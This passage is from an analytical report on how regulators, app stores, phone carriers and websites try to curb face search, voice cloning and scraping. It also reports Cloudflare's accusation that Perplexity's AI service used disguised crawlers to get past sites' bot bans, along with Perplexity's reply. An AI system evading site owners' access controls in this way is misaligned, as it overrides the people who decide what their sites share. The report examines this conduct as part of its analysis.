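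Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the main questions, including whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour or only helps its customers to do so, and whether work for foreign governments puts a private company outside the law. Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in support of the regulator, argues that only governments can claim such an exemption. If Clearview loses, more than four years of litigation would have settled only whether the regulator may act, and a lower tribunal would still have to decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified.

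Clearview also argued that a deletion order could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. This may be an exaggeration, but complying would be difficult. A face template doesn't record nationality, so Clearview would presumably have to guess which of its 60 billion pictures show people in Britain. It would also have to keep recognising those people in new pictures to leave them out.

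### The Illinois law

Illinois has had more success, partly because Clearview is an American company, based in New York. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires a company to get written consent before it collects the geometry of someone's face. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and can claim $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one, which adds up quickly when a company has indexed millions of people. The law led to the court order that closed Clearview's database to private customers, which has changed the company's behaviour more visibly than all the European fines have.

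PimEyes responded to the same law by stating in its April 2023 privacy policy that it offered no services in Illinois and had taken all possible technical measures to block data linked to the state's residents. Later that month, the Cook County prosecutors searched for four residents, one of them a private citizen, from a computer and a phone in Illinois. All four searches worked, which shows that PimEyes had neither blocked users in Illinois nor removed everyone who lived there.

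A separate group of lawsuits against Clearview sought compensation for people across the United States. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the two sides agreed in 2023 that the victims would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it was sold or listed on the stock market. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of its revenue over a limited period. The stake was worth about $52 million, based on an estimate that valued the company at $225 million. Each person in Illinois would have got ten times as much as someone in most other states, and each person in California, New York or Virginia five times as much.

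The settlement placed no new limits on what Clearview could do. It would also have given the people in the database a financial interest in Clearview selling more searches, since that would make their stake worth more. Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, complained that members of the group would in effect be endorsing the conduct they were suing over, and might get no money. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected.

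On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval of the settlement and sent the case back to the lower court. Hamilton wrote that the group receiving a single share had not been properly represented, because no one from it had agreed to the division. The court saw no inherent problem with paying people in the form of a stake in Clearview, or with the lack of an order to stop. It reasoned that Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model voluntarily, that a trial might have used up its assets, and that the existing ACLU order had already weakened the strongest argument for a new one.

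Outside Illinois the legal claims are weaker. The court called the nationwide claim "speculative" because the plaintiffs accused Clearview only of copying and analysing public photos, not of hacking or trickery. In April 2025 Vermont filed its own lawsuit that could bar the company from operating there. But whether Americans can stop somebody from indexing their face depends largely on where they live, and most have no law like BIPA.

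### The EU ban on untargeted face scraping

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". This ban suits face search better than a rule against harmful uses would, because a regulator doesn't need to find a victim or prove what a customer intended. Showing how the company builds its index should be enough. The ban also applies to PimEyes' rivals, so if regulators enforced it against all of them, a blocked customer would have fewer alternatives.

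For well over a year Germany had nobody to enforce it. In the summer of 2026 parliament gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms and energy networks, in the *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (2026). By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes, which was still selling subscriptions to Germans. The agency can also investigate on its own initiative. It told Koever that it doesn't comment on planned or current proceedings, so it may have started work without announcing it.

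The agency would first have to decide whether the ban covers PimEyes. Koever thinks it very probably does, and Lewandowski's description of the index supports her. Gobronidze would presumably repeat that his company doesn't do face recognition. A company that stopped collecting pictures might also argue that the words "create or expand" don't cover selling searches of those it already had. PimEyes can't use that argument while its crawler keeps adding faces, and an old index would become less useful every year.

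A fine could reach €35 million or 7% of PimEyes's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If PimEyes ignored the fine, as Clearview has ignored its Italian fine, the agency would face the same problem as the Hamburg authority and would need help from companies that PimEyes depends on in Europe.

The German government's draft laws from 2026 would let the police compare a suspect's face with pictures from the internet. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue in *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“* that these powers would break EU law, and they call for a general ban on mass biometric recognition by public bodies and private companies. AlgorithmWatch had commissioned Lewandowski's report to find out whether the police could run such a search without a database, and he concluded that they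 couldn't. If he is right, a strict reading of the ban would rule out the government's plans as well as PimEyes, so ministers have a reason to prefer a looser reading.

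## What can the application and the delivery network stop?

The parts of a pipeline first come together in the application, so its author knows what the whole system is for, while the suppliers have to guess. That knowledge helps only if the author is honest. Nguyen and Ardayfio could have removed any refusal from I-XRAY, and the studio behind the fake dating profiles could have done the same, since it also wrote its own apps. Outsiders have more influence if the author is a large company with something to lose, or if the product has to reach people through somebody else's network, such as an app store or a telephone carrier.

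### Meta's NameTag

On 13 February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, possibly within the year. Wearers could identify people in front of them and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had considered two versions of the feature, which the company called NameTag. One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms. The other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram, and would have put much of I-XRAY into a finished product.

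Meta would have supplied the glasses, the application, the assistant and the data, so it could not have pointed to another company as I-XRAY's suppliers did. It also expected objections. An internal memo quoted by EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment" when likely critics "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

EPIC wrote to the FTC and to regulators in nine states as soon as the story appeared, and three senators later demanded information from Meta. EPIC reports that 64 organisations sent a joint letter on 31 March to Meta, Ray-Ban's parent company and several authorities. Another letter, dated 13 April and published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), urged Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to halt the plans and publicly disavow them. It came from 75 organisations, including advocates for survivors of domestic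 violence. Meta said only that it was still "thinking through" whether to release such a feature, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses*.

By then, parts of NameTag were already on people's phones. On 4 June, WIRED reported that it had found the code in the Meta AI app, which connects the glasses to a phone. Horne (2026) explains in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta had added core components as early as January. The app was on 50 million phones, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

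The code was dormant. If Meta had activated it, it would have turned each face into a template and compared that with a database on the wearer's phone. It would also have cropped, indexed and stored the faces it did not recognise, for later processing. Even a version that recognised only the wearer's own connections could therefore have kept pictures of strangers.

Meta removed nearly all of this in an update on 5 June. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) report in *VICTORY*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, that the group had confirmed WIRED's findings by examining the app's code without running it. The update appears to have removed the recognition models, the databases and the code for "Person recognized" alerts.

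Meta's vice president of communications, Andy Stone, told WIRED that the company couldn't explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". He called it purely exploratory and said Meta had made no final decision. Constantin reports that Meta denied any connection between the removal and WIRED's story. Customers had no such feature, as Stone said, but Meta had written enough of it for outsiders to describe how it would work. The company declined to answer ten questions, including whether it had already built the database of faces and whether data about unrecognised people would ever go to its servers. According to Virtual Reality News, Meta has not since announced NameTag as a product.

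Public exposure of a large company stopped NameTag, at least for now. No technical barrier stopped it, and Meta could restore the code in another update. Months of letters had not persuaded Meta to disavow the plan, but it removed the code about a day after WIRED published its story. The letters may still have helped by showing Meta how many organisations would use such a story against it. Meta had already settled an expensive lawsuit over Facebook's face recognition, and it has millions of glasses to sell. PimEyes, by contrast, still sells face searches after years of bad publicity.

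The exposure also depended on where Meta put the code. Outsiders can examine an app on a phone, but WIRED and EFF would have had much less to inspect if the recognition had run on Meta's servers. EFF doesn't want to rely on the company's "good will" and is asking for privacy laws that let individuals sue, as the Illinois law does.

### App stores as gatekeepers

Most phone apps reach their users through Apple's or Google's store. Reviewers there can try a finished application and read what its developer says it does, so they know more about its purpose than the provider of a language model would. They can also keep it from millions of people with a single rejection.

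Google used this power in 2013, when it announced that it would not approve any face recognition apps for Google Glass, a headset it was then testing. A small company still developed one for identifying strangers, coincidentally also called NameTag, but could not offer it through Google's official channel. A US senator also asked the company to delay the release. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015, so the ban was never tested by much demand.

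In February 2020, Apple suspended Clearview's developer account after BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview had been giving customers its iPhone app through a programme meant for companies' own employees. Apple objected to how Clearview distributed the app, not to face search, and customers could still use Clearview in a web browser.

In October 2025 Apple removed Tea, an app on which women warned one another about men they had dated. Tea also let them search for other uses of a man's photo, which can expose a false dating profile. Apple cited poor moderation and privacy complaints, including some about minors' personal information. It also removed a copycat app for men, but both apps stayed in Google's store. The removal of Tea may have protected some men from false accusations, but it also took a safety tool away from women with iPhones.

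Apple's rules forbid more than these removals suggest. They ban apps that compile personal information about people without their consent, even from public databases. That seems to cover people-search apps, yet companies such as BeenVerified have offered them for the iPhone. The rules also forbid "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features", which appears to include Meta's NameTag code, but it was journalists who drew attention to the code. In 2024 Apple removed three apps that made fake nude pictures, but only after 404 Media sent it the links.

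Voice-cloning apps have met less resistance. In June 2025, three months after Consumer Reports found that Speechify relied on a ticked box to confirm consent, Apple gave Speechify's app an annual design award for inclusivity. The app does help people with dyslexia or poor sight by reading text aloud, and a store that judges the whole product will mostly see that benefit. The store would have to test the cloning feature separately, as Consumer Reports did, to notice the weak consent check.

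Removing an app from a store also leaves several ways to get the same service. PimEyes is a website and needs no store's approval. Developers can install their own software on their phones, so Apple and Google could not have kept I-XRAY from its builders. Stores are better at preventing a face search tool from becoming a popular app than at stopping someone who already knows where to find one.

The stores' power to block a stalker's app can also serve governments. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of immigration officers so that others could avoid them, after the US attorney general demanded it. Google removed similar apps. The following month Google's store was offering Mobile Identify, a government app that local police could use to scan faces for immigration enforcement.

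### The fake Biden call

Telephone carriers are similar gatekeepers for voice cloning, because a cloned voice is of little use to an impersonator until somebody hears it. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It complained about "a bunch of malarkey" and told Democrats to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

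Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was responsible for the calls. The campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, was paying him at the time but said it had known nothing about them. Kramer needed only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150 to make the recording, according to *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (Starks, 2024). The acquaintance, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made it with ElevenLabs in under 20 minutes, at a cost of one dollar. ElevenLabs later suspended the account.

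The *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, traces the rest of the chain. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which phones lists of people and plays them a message. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corp., a company under the same ownership. Life passed calls to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them onto the public telephone network. By Life's count, voters received 9,581 calls, and Lingo's records showed it had carried 3,978 of them.

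The calls displayed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic party, who had no part in them. Sullivan was helping to run a campaign for voters to write Biden's name on the ballot, the opposite of what the message urged. Showing a false number to mislead people is called spoofing and is illegal in the United States.

Sending recorded messages and carrying calls are both ordinary businesses. Voice Broadcasting was probably in the best position to refuse, because it handled both the recording and the request to send it. Anyone there who played the message would have heard the president apparently telling his own supporters not to vote. Lingo could learn much less about the calls' purpose from the calls themselves and the number they displayed. But the FCC has detailed rules about what carriers must do with that number, and it proposed fines for Kramer and Lingo.

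### How caller ID authentication works

A telephone network can carry a false caller ID because the caller's equipment supplies the number. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for authenticating caller ID, the first carrier takes responsibility for the number by attaching a digitally signed statement to the call, with one of three levels of attestation.

| Level | What the first carrier states |
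|---|---|
| A, full | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B, partial | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C, gateway | It has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call arrived from abroad |

The statement travels with the call. The last carrier checks the signature and uses the level, along with other information, to decide whether to connect the call, block it or label it suspicious. A governing body controls which carriers can get the certificates they need to sign. Investigators can also use the signatures to trace a call to its source.

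The FCC required most carriers to adopt the system on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Older equipment can lose the signature on the way, so many calls reach the last carrier without one.

A signature proves which carrier made the statement, but the statement may still be false. The signature also gives no information about the voice on the line. If the first carrier is careless, a signature can make a spoofed call look more trustworthy than it would without one.

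### Lingo's wrong attestation

Lingo signed all 3,978 calls with an A. It first told the FCC that its equipment had done this by mistake. A month later it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. That contract was a one-page form from July 2021 on which Life had ticked a box certifying that it would identify its customers and had a verified association with the numbers they used. Lingo had relied on the form ever since and never checked Life's right to use Sullivan's number.

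The form had the same weakness as the checkboxes some voice-cloning services rely on. The FCC ruled that a carrier can't meet its duty with a "generic, blanket, check-the-box 'agreement'".

Shortly before the FCC published its notice in May 2024, Lingo told the agency that 13,235 calls from Life had carried Sullivan's number with an A, more than Life's count of all the calls. The FCC had no time to check the new figure. It proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified.

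CyberScoop's *Telecom behind AI-powered Biden robocall agrees to $1 million FCC fine* reports that FCC commissioner Nathan Simington agreed Lingo had done too little but thought it had "probably complied with industry standards". He argued that the FCC had never told carriers exactly how to verify a number and was now creating the rule by punishing a carrier for breaking it. The industry standard partly supports him, because it lets a carrier establish a customer's right to a number through a "business agreement", and Lingo had an agreement of a sort. But the standard also requires the carrier to have "ascertained" that right, and a form signed two and a half years earlier could hardly show who was entitled to use Sullivan's number in 2024.

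Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million. It also had to appoint a senior manager who understood the authentication rules, train its staff and report any breach within 15 days of discovering it. The settlement lets Lingo give an A only if it supplied the number to the caller. Lingo must also check customers' identities and lines of business against independent records, and accept calls from other carriers only if they take precautions of their own. Under those terms Life's calls could not have received an A, because Lingo did not supply Sullivan's number.

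Whether better checks would have stopped the calls is less certain. The FCC thinks Lingo would probably have discovered the hoax if it had known its customer properly, and asking for proof that Life could use Sullivan's number might well have exposed the spoofing. But Lingo knew Life, so the correct attestation level was presumably a B, and networks deliver many calls with a B. Kramer could also have displayed a number he was entitled to use, in which case the fake Biden message would have reached voters with a correct A.

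The FCC had a stronger sanction than the fine. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, it ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told all other American carriers that they could refuse Lingo's traffic entirely if it failed to act within 48 hours. Lingo had a strong reason to cooperate, because a carrier can't offer much of a telephone service if other carriers refuse its traffic. But the primary was already over, so the FCC could only prevent the next set of calls. European regulators have no comparable sanction to use against PimEyes.

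### What happened to Kramer

Kramer said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, although he admitted his role publicly only after NBC News revealed it. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against him for the spoofing and confirmed it in September 2024. New Hampshire charged him with 13 felonies and 13 misdemeanours.

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of every charge that went to trial. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national Democratic party had not approved its date, and that he had not impersonated a candidate. Biden's name was not on the ballot or in the recording. After the verdict Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine. The League of Women Voters and several New Hampshire residents also sued Kramer and Lingo for damages.

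Lingo, which had not known what the recording said, settled within seven months of the calls, while the man who ordered them was defying his fine more than a year later. This is roughly what Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers predicts. A carrier's business depends on the regulator and on other carriers, so a penalty gives it a strong reason to change. The acquittal didn't affect the FCC's case, because the ban on spoofing doesn't depend on whether the primary counted or whether Biden was a candidate.

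### Have cloned-voice calls become rarer?

Nobody has a good count of cloned-voice calls from before or after 2024, so nobody can say whether the rules on carriers have reduced them. Carriers record numbers and connections, not whether a voice is genuine. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. Those totals include lawful calls, such as appointment reminders, but nothing in them suggests that authentication has made automated calling much harder.

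The FCC has had more success against particular campaigns. According to the FCC (2024), its actions led to a 99% drop in scam calls about car warranties and an 88% drop within a month in scam calls about student loans. These campaigns made enormous numbers of similar calls, so investigators could find the carriers responsible and other carriers could cut them off. The same method should work against anyone who plays one cloned message to thousands of people, though the FCC's figures don't concern cloned voices.

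Within weeks of the New Hampshire calls, the FCC also clarified the law, ruling unanimously that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the rules on robocalls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using one, even if they display their own number. Political consultants and telemarketers with a business to protect have much more reason to obey than fraudsters who are already breaking more serious laws.

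Network rules are least useful against a call to one person. Suppose a man buys a phone, clones a teenager's voice from a video and rings her grandmother to ask for bail money. He is using his own number, so his carrier can truthfully give the call an A. He makes only one call, so the network has no pattern to detect. The grandmother may not recognise the number, but the voice says the police have taken her granddaughter's phone. Knowing the customer doesn't tell the carrier what he is about to say, though it helps investigators afterwards if he bought the phone in his real name.

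He can also bypass the telephone network by using a messaging app. In the summer of 2025 somebody imitating Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, used Signal to contact at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left AI-generated voice messages for some of them. STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover such apps, and Signal encrypts messages so that even the company can't listen to them.

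Carriers could in principle run a detector for synthetic speech on every call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country makes 500 million calls a day and that 1,000 of them use a cloned voice to deceive someone. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 innocent calls would find 900 frauds and raise about 500,000 false alarms. Some of the false alarms would come from people who use a synthetic voice because they have lost their own. The carrier would also have to monitor everybody's conversations.

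A check on the recipient's own phone, a kind of downstream defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, avoids part of this problem. On some Google Pixel phones, software can listen for signs of a scam, such as an urgent demand for gift cards, and warn the owner during the call. It doesn't need to detect whether the voice is cloned, so it can also catch a fraudster who uses a ready-made voice or his own. The end-to-end argument works better here than it did for I-XRAY, because the software protects the person who controls it. But that person has to own a suitable phone and turn the feature on before the call.

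## Can data sources keep scrapers out?

I-XRAY could name a stranger only because websites had served their pages to scrapers, first to PimEyes when it built its index and later to the students' own program. Each site could have refused before anyone pointed a camera at Hoda. But a site receives little information about a visitor beyond the address of the requested page, an IP address and a self-reported name for the visitor's software. A search engine, a historian and a stalker can all send nearly the same request. Stronger measures block more of these visitors, but few are better at distinguishing between them.

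### Asking scrapers to stay away

The mildest measure is robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages a site doesn't want automated visitors to access. It dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. The file can set separate rules for each named bot, so a site can allow a search engine's crawler and disallow one that collects text for training AI. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examines how startups' websites treat these two kinds of crawler. But a profiler has no reason to give a bot a name that reveals its purpose, and even a correctly named bot can ignore the file.

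In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured how often bots obey robots.txt. They tested four versions of the file on a busy Duke University website, each for two weeks. The first contained the site's usual rules, for comparison. The second set a 30-second wait between pages, the third limited most bots to one part of the site, and the fourth banned most bots from the whole site. On average, bots obeyed the request to wait on 62% of visits, the partial ban on 31% and the full ban on 26%.

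| Bot | Operator | Wait 30 seconds | Partial ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Python-requests | Anyone | 46% | 5% | 1% |
| Headless Chrome | Anyone | 4% | 28% | 1% |

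The last two are general-purpose tools that any programmer can use to fetch pages, and their compliance with the full ban was the worst or nearly the worst. A homemade pipeline like I-XRAY would probably use something similar. So robots.txt deters some large companies with a reputation to protect but does little to stop a lone programmer.

The figures for waiting overstate the effect of asking bots to wait, because many already left 30 seconds between pages before the request, and a bot that visited only once counted as compliant. In each test of a ban, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file. The study also covers only bots that give a recognisable name, which made about 42% of the visits in the researchers' wider data from 36 sites. The rest came from people and from bots that didn't identify themselves. Some of the violations may also have come from scrapers using a respectable bot's name.

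An earlier, smaller experiment, described by Kim and colleagues, was more encouraging. Seven AI bots visited the test site, and all six whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so. Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, ignored the file. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge bots, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests to its customers' sites in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit benefits from such findings, but it sees many more sites than either group of researchers did.

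### Rate limits and login walls

A rate limit refuses visitors who load too many pages too quickly. It separates scrapers by size, not by whether they are harmful. If a site allows each visitor 1,000 pages a day, a stalker can still load six pages about one woman, but an archive that wants ten million pages would need about 27 years.

Rate limits can still hinder a pipeline at an earlier stage, because a face search engine has to copy pages in bulk before anyone can search them. Lermen and colleagues also want limits on bulk access, because unmasking thousands of pseudonymous accounts requires thousands of people's posts.

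A login wall requires visitors to open an account and accept the site's terms. The site can then review what an account has done and close it, as PimEyes did with the students. The site still can't tell why someone is reading a profile, and the wall shuts out search engines and casual readers. Scrapers can also misuse the features behind the wall. In 2021 the details of about 533 million Facebook users appeared online after scrapers misused a tool for finding friends by their phone numbers. The Irish regulator fined the company €265 million.

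### Blocking by default

Bot detection compares a visitor's behaviour with that of a person using a browser. Some sites add a puzzle, but Kim and colleagues note that AI now solves such puzzles easily and that people still find them a nuisance.

Cloudflare, a network company, handles the traffic of roughly a fifth of all websites, so it can spot a scraper that makes only a few visits to each site. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner chose to admit them, which protects owners who don't know about robots.txt.

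A month later Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of evading such blocks. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots from them and then asked Perplexity about their contents. Perplexity's answers included details from the sites. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, the company used others disguised as an ordinary browser, and that these made three to six million requests a day across Cloudflare's network. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped crawling when it found the ban. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

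Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer someone's question is acting for that person, like a browser, and isn't a crawler. Misattributed traffic might explain the millions of requests, but it doesn't easily explain how Perplexity knew what was on the test sites.

The second point is stronger, because a blind man who asks an assistant to read him a news page has as good a claim to the page as a sighted reader. But I-XRAY's program also fetched pages one at a time for a user who wanted to know something, so a site that admits every assistant acting for a user also admits the profiler's assistant.

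Cloudflare and others are developing signatures that let a bot prove who runs it. These would stop scrapers from posing as a reputable company's bot. Like the signatures on telephone calls, they would not show the purpose, and even a known bot can have several purposes. When Cloudflare introduced its default, Google was using the same crawler for its search results and for the AI summaries above them, so a site that objected to the summaries could not block the crawler without also disappearing from Google.

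Sites can also charge for access. Cloudflare has been testing a system that lets a site set a price for crawlers and turn away those that don't pay. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. Charging selects scrapers by budget, so a company that sells surveillance software to governments might well be able to afford the fee, but a doctoral student probably couldn't.

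### Suing scrapers

A lawsuit is the most forceful measure, and the best-known American case ended in a loss for the scraper, though it is often remembered as a victory for scrapers. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and sold the predictions to employers. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017. A federal appeals court held in 2019, and again in 2022, that copying public pages probably doesn't break the law against computer hacking. But later in 2022, the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop scraping and delete the data.

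So a site's terms became the more promising way to keep scrapers out, but they have limits too. In January 2024 a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not bar Bright Data, which sells scraped data, from copying public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. Meta dropped the rest of its case. After the ruling, a site seemed to need a login wall for its terms to bind scrapers.

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, and Anthropic tried to move the case to federal court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that Judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, citing 100,000 alleged visits by Anthropic's bots. If other courts reason the same way, visiting a site often enough could amount to accepting its terms. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, and Reddit still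 has to prove its five claims.

Two further cases concern SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results and sells them. Both rely on a part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others in October 2025 over posts taken from Google's results. On 31 July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the suit proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, including claims against Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026).

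A judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi in July 2026, though Google may refile, Masnick writes on Techdirt. He finds it obnoxious that a company which grew by scraping the web should sue another for scraping. His earlier Techdirt article, *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), objects to Reddit's case on similar grounds. The people who wrote the posts own the copyright in them, not Reddit.

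His objection also explains why these cases do little for somebody like Hoda. The plaintiffs are protecting their servers and licence fees. If Reddit wins everything it asks for, scrapers will have to pay for the posts or leave them alone, but a customer who pays can still analyse who wrote them. A site also has to find a scraper before it can sue. Privacy law, by contrast, aims to protect the people in the data, as in the rulings against Clearview and the EU's ban on building face databases by scraping.

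### Does opting out work?

The other kind of refusal is to stop holding the data. If a people-search site deletes a woman's profile, it no longer has to judge who is asking for it. In their removal guide, Nguyen and Ardayfio promised that once people had erased themselves from PimEyes and FastPeopleSearch, the technology "immediately becomes ineffective".

The promise is nearly right for the exact pipeline the students built. I-XRAY failed on Joseph Cox, who had opted out of PimEyes. But they later added a note to the same document saying they were getting "a few reports" that FastPeopleSearch was unreliable and that people couldn't remove themselves. They offered to try to fix the problem for anyone who wrote to them, but two students can't do that for everyone in a database that covers much of the United States. Anyone rebuilding the pipeline could also use a different people-search site.

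Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* shows how much the other sites matter. In 2023, its testers looked for 32 volunteers from California and New York on 13 people-search sites, not including FastPeopleSearch. For four of the volunteers, they filled in every opt-out form by hand. The sites removed 33 of those volunteers' 47 profiles (70%) within a week, and the published totals show no further removals in the next four months.

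The other 28 volunteers each got one of seven paid removal services. The services removed only 117 of 332 profiles (35%), and all 28 people could still be found somewhere. Price was a poor guide to effectiveness, since EasyOptOuts removed 65% for about $20 a year, while Confidently removed 4% for $120. The testers tried each service on only four people, so the exact ranking means little. The results may understate what the services can do, because the testers gave them only a name, an address and a date of birth, or overstate it, because the testers didn't check whether deleted profiles came back.

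In 2023, California required data brokers to honour opt-outs and New York did not, yet the sites removed 36% of the Californians' profiles and 43% of the New Yorkers'. With so few volunteers, the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the law helped.

Even 70% is a poor result for somebody in hiding, because a stalker needs only one surviving profile. The testers filled in forms for volunteers who had about 12 profiles each. If each removal succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 disappear is 0.7¹², or a little over 1%. For an even chance of removing all 12, each removal would have to succeed about 94% of the time.

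Some data brokers, which collect people's details from wherever they can, have made it needlessly hard for people to have those details removed. In 2025 The Markup and CalMatters, two news organisations, found that more than 30 brokers had added code telling search engines not to list their opt-out pages. Much of the code has since been removed, according to The Markup's *It's easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026). But Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a third of data brokers still failed to fulfil requests under state privacy laws.

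### One request for every broker

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026, lets a person use a single form to send a request to every data broker registered with the state. Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August, and over 650 were registered by October.

*DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, explains the method. A resident enters details such as her name, email address and phone number. DROP immediately turns them into scrambled codes and never stores or shares the originals. Each broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matching codes. A broker that finds a match must delete what it holds about her, apart from exempt information. Brokers must repeat the process every 45 days and delete her data again if they reacquire it. This addresses one of the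 main complaints about opting out by hand, that profiles reappear.

The matching can also fail. If a broker identifies a woman only by an old phone number and she forgets to enter it, the broker will report "record not found" and keep the record. If her details match several people, the broker may keep the data but must stop selling it. When the broker is a people-search site, this should protect her almost as well as deletion, because the site's business is selling profiles.

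The first results look impressive. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), over 550,000 people had signed up by early October; for 99% of them, at least one broker had deleted their information, and for 70%, at least 100 brokers had. In November the agency's departing director said that over 600,000 users had averaged more than 200 deletions each (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*).

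Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a series on a privacy app's blog, asks what these figures count. Brokers report the outcome of each request themselves, and the agency's October announcement referred to profiles "being reported deleted". A broker can owe $200 a day for each deletion request it fails to carry out, so it has a strong reason to comply but also a reason to report that it has. An outside test would help, and The Markup began recruiting volunteers for one in June with *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026).

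Even if companies report honestly, 200 deletions could include many advertising profiles and still leave a woman's address public, because most of the 650 companies aren't people-search sites. Those sites rely heavily on public records such as property deeds and court cases, and information from these records is exempt. DROP's largest gap is therefore close to the step that I-XRAY needed.

The system also depends on brokers registering. California fined a Virginia company $36,400 for registering late and made it promise to honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. The state would have more trouble with a site like the one the students used, which showed no sign of an owner.

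A law that protects fewer people can be stricter. In 2020 a gunman who had researched a federal judge online went to her home in New Jersey and killed her son, Daniel. The state then passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies remove their home addresses, and sue for at least $1,000 if a company refuses. Many people being followed by a former partner face a similar danger, but the law doesn't cover most of them because they don't hold those jobs.

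### Photos that resist recognition

People who want to keep posting photos of themselves can try to make them useless to a facial recognition system. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that makes tiny changes to a photo before its owner posts it. Viewers barely notice the changes, but a model trained on the altered photos learns the wrong features, so it fails to recognise unaltered pictures of the same person. In the researchers' tests, Fawkes worked more than 95% of the time, and it defeated the commercial services they tried.

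Keeping scrapers out is an attractive way to refuse because the staff photo stays visible to visitors and search engines on the employer's site, and nobody has to guess why they are looking.

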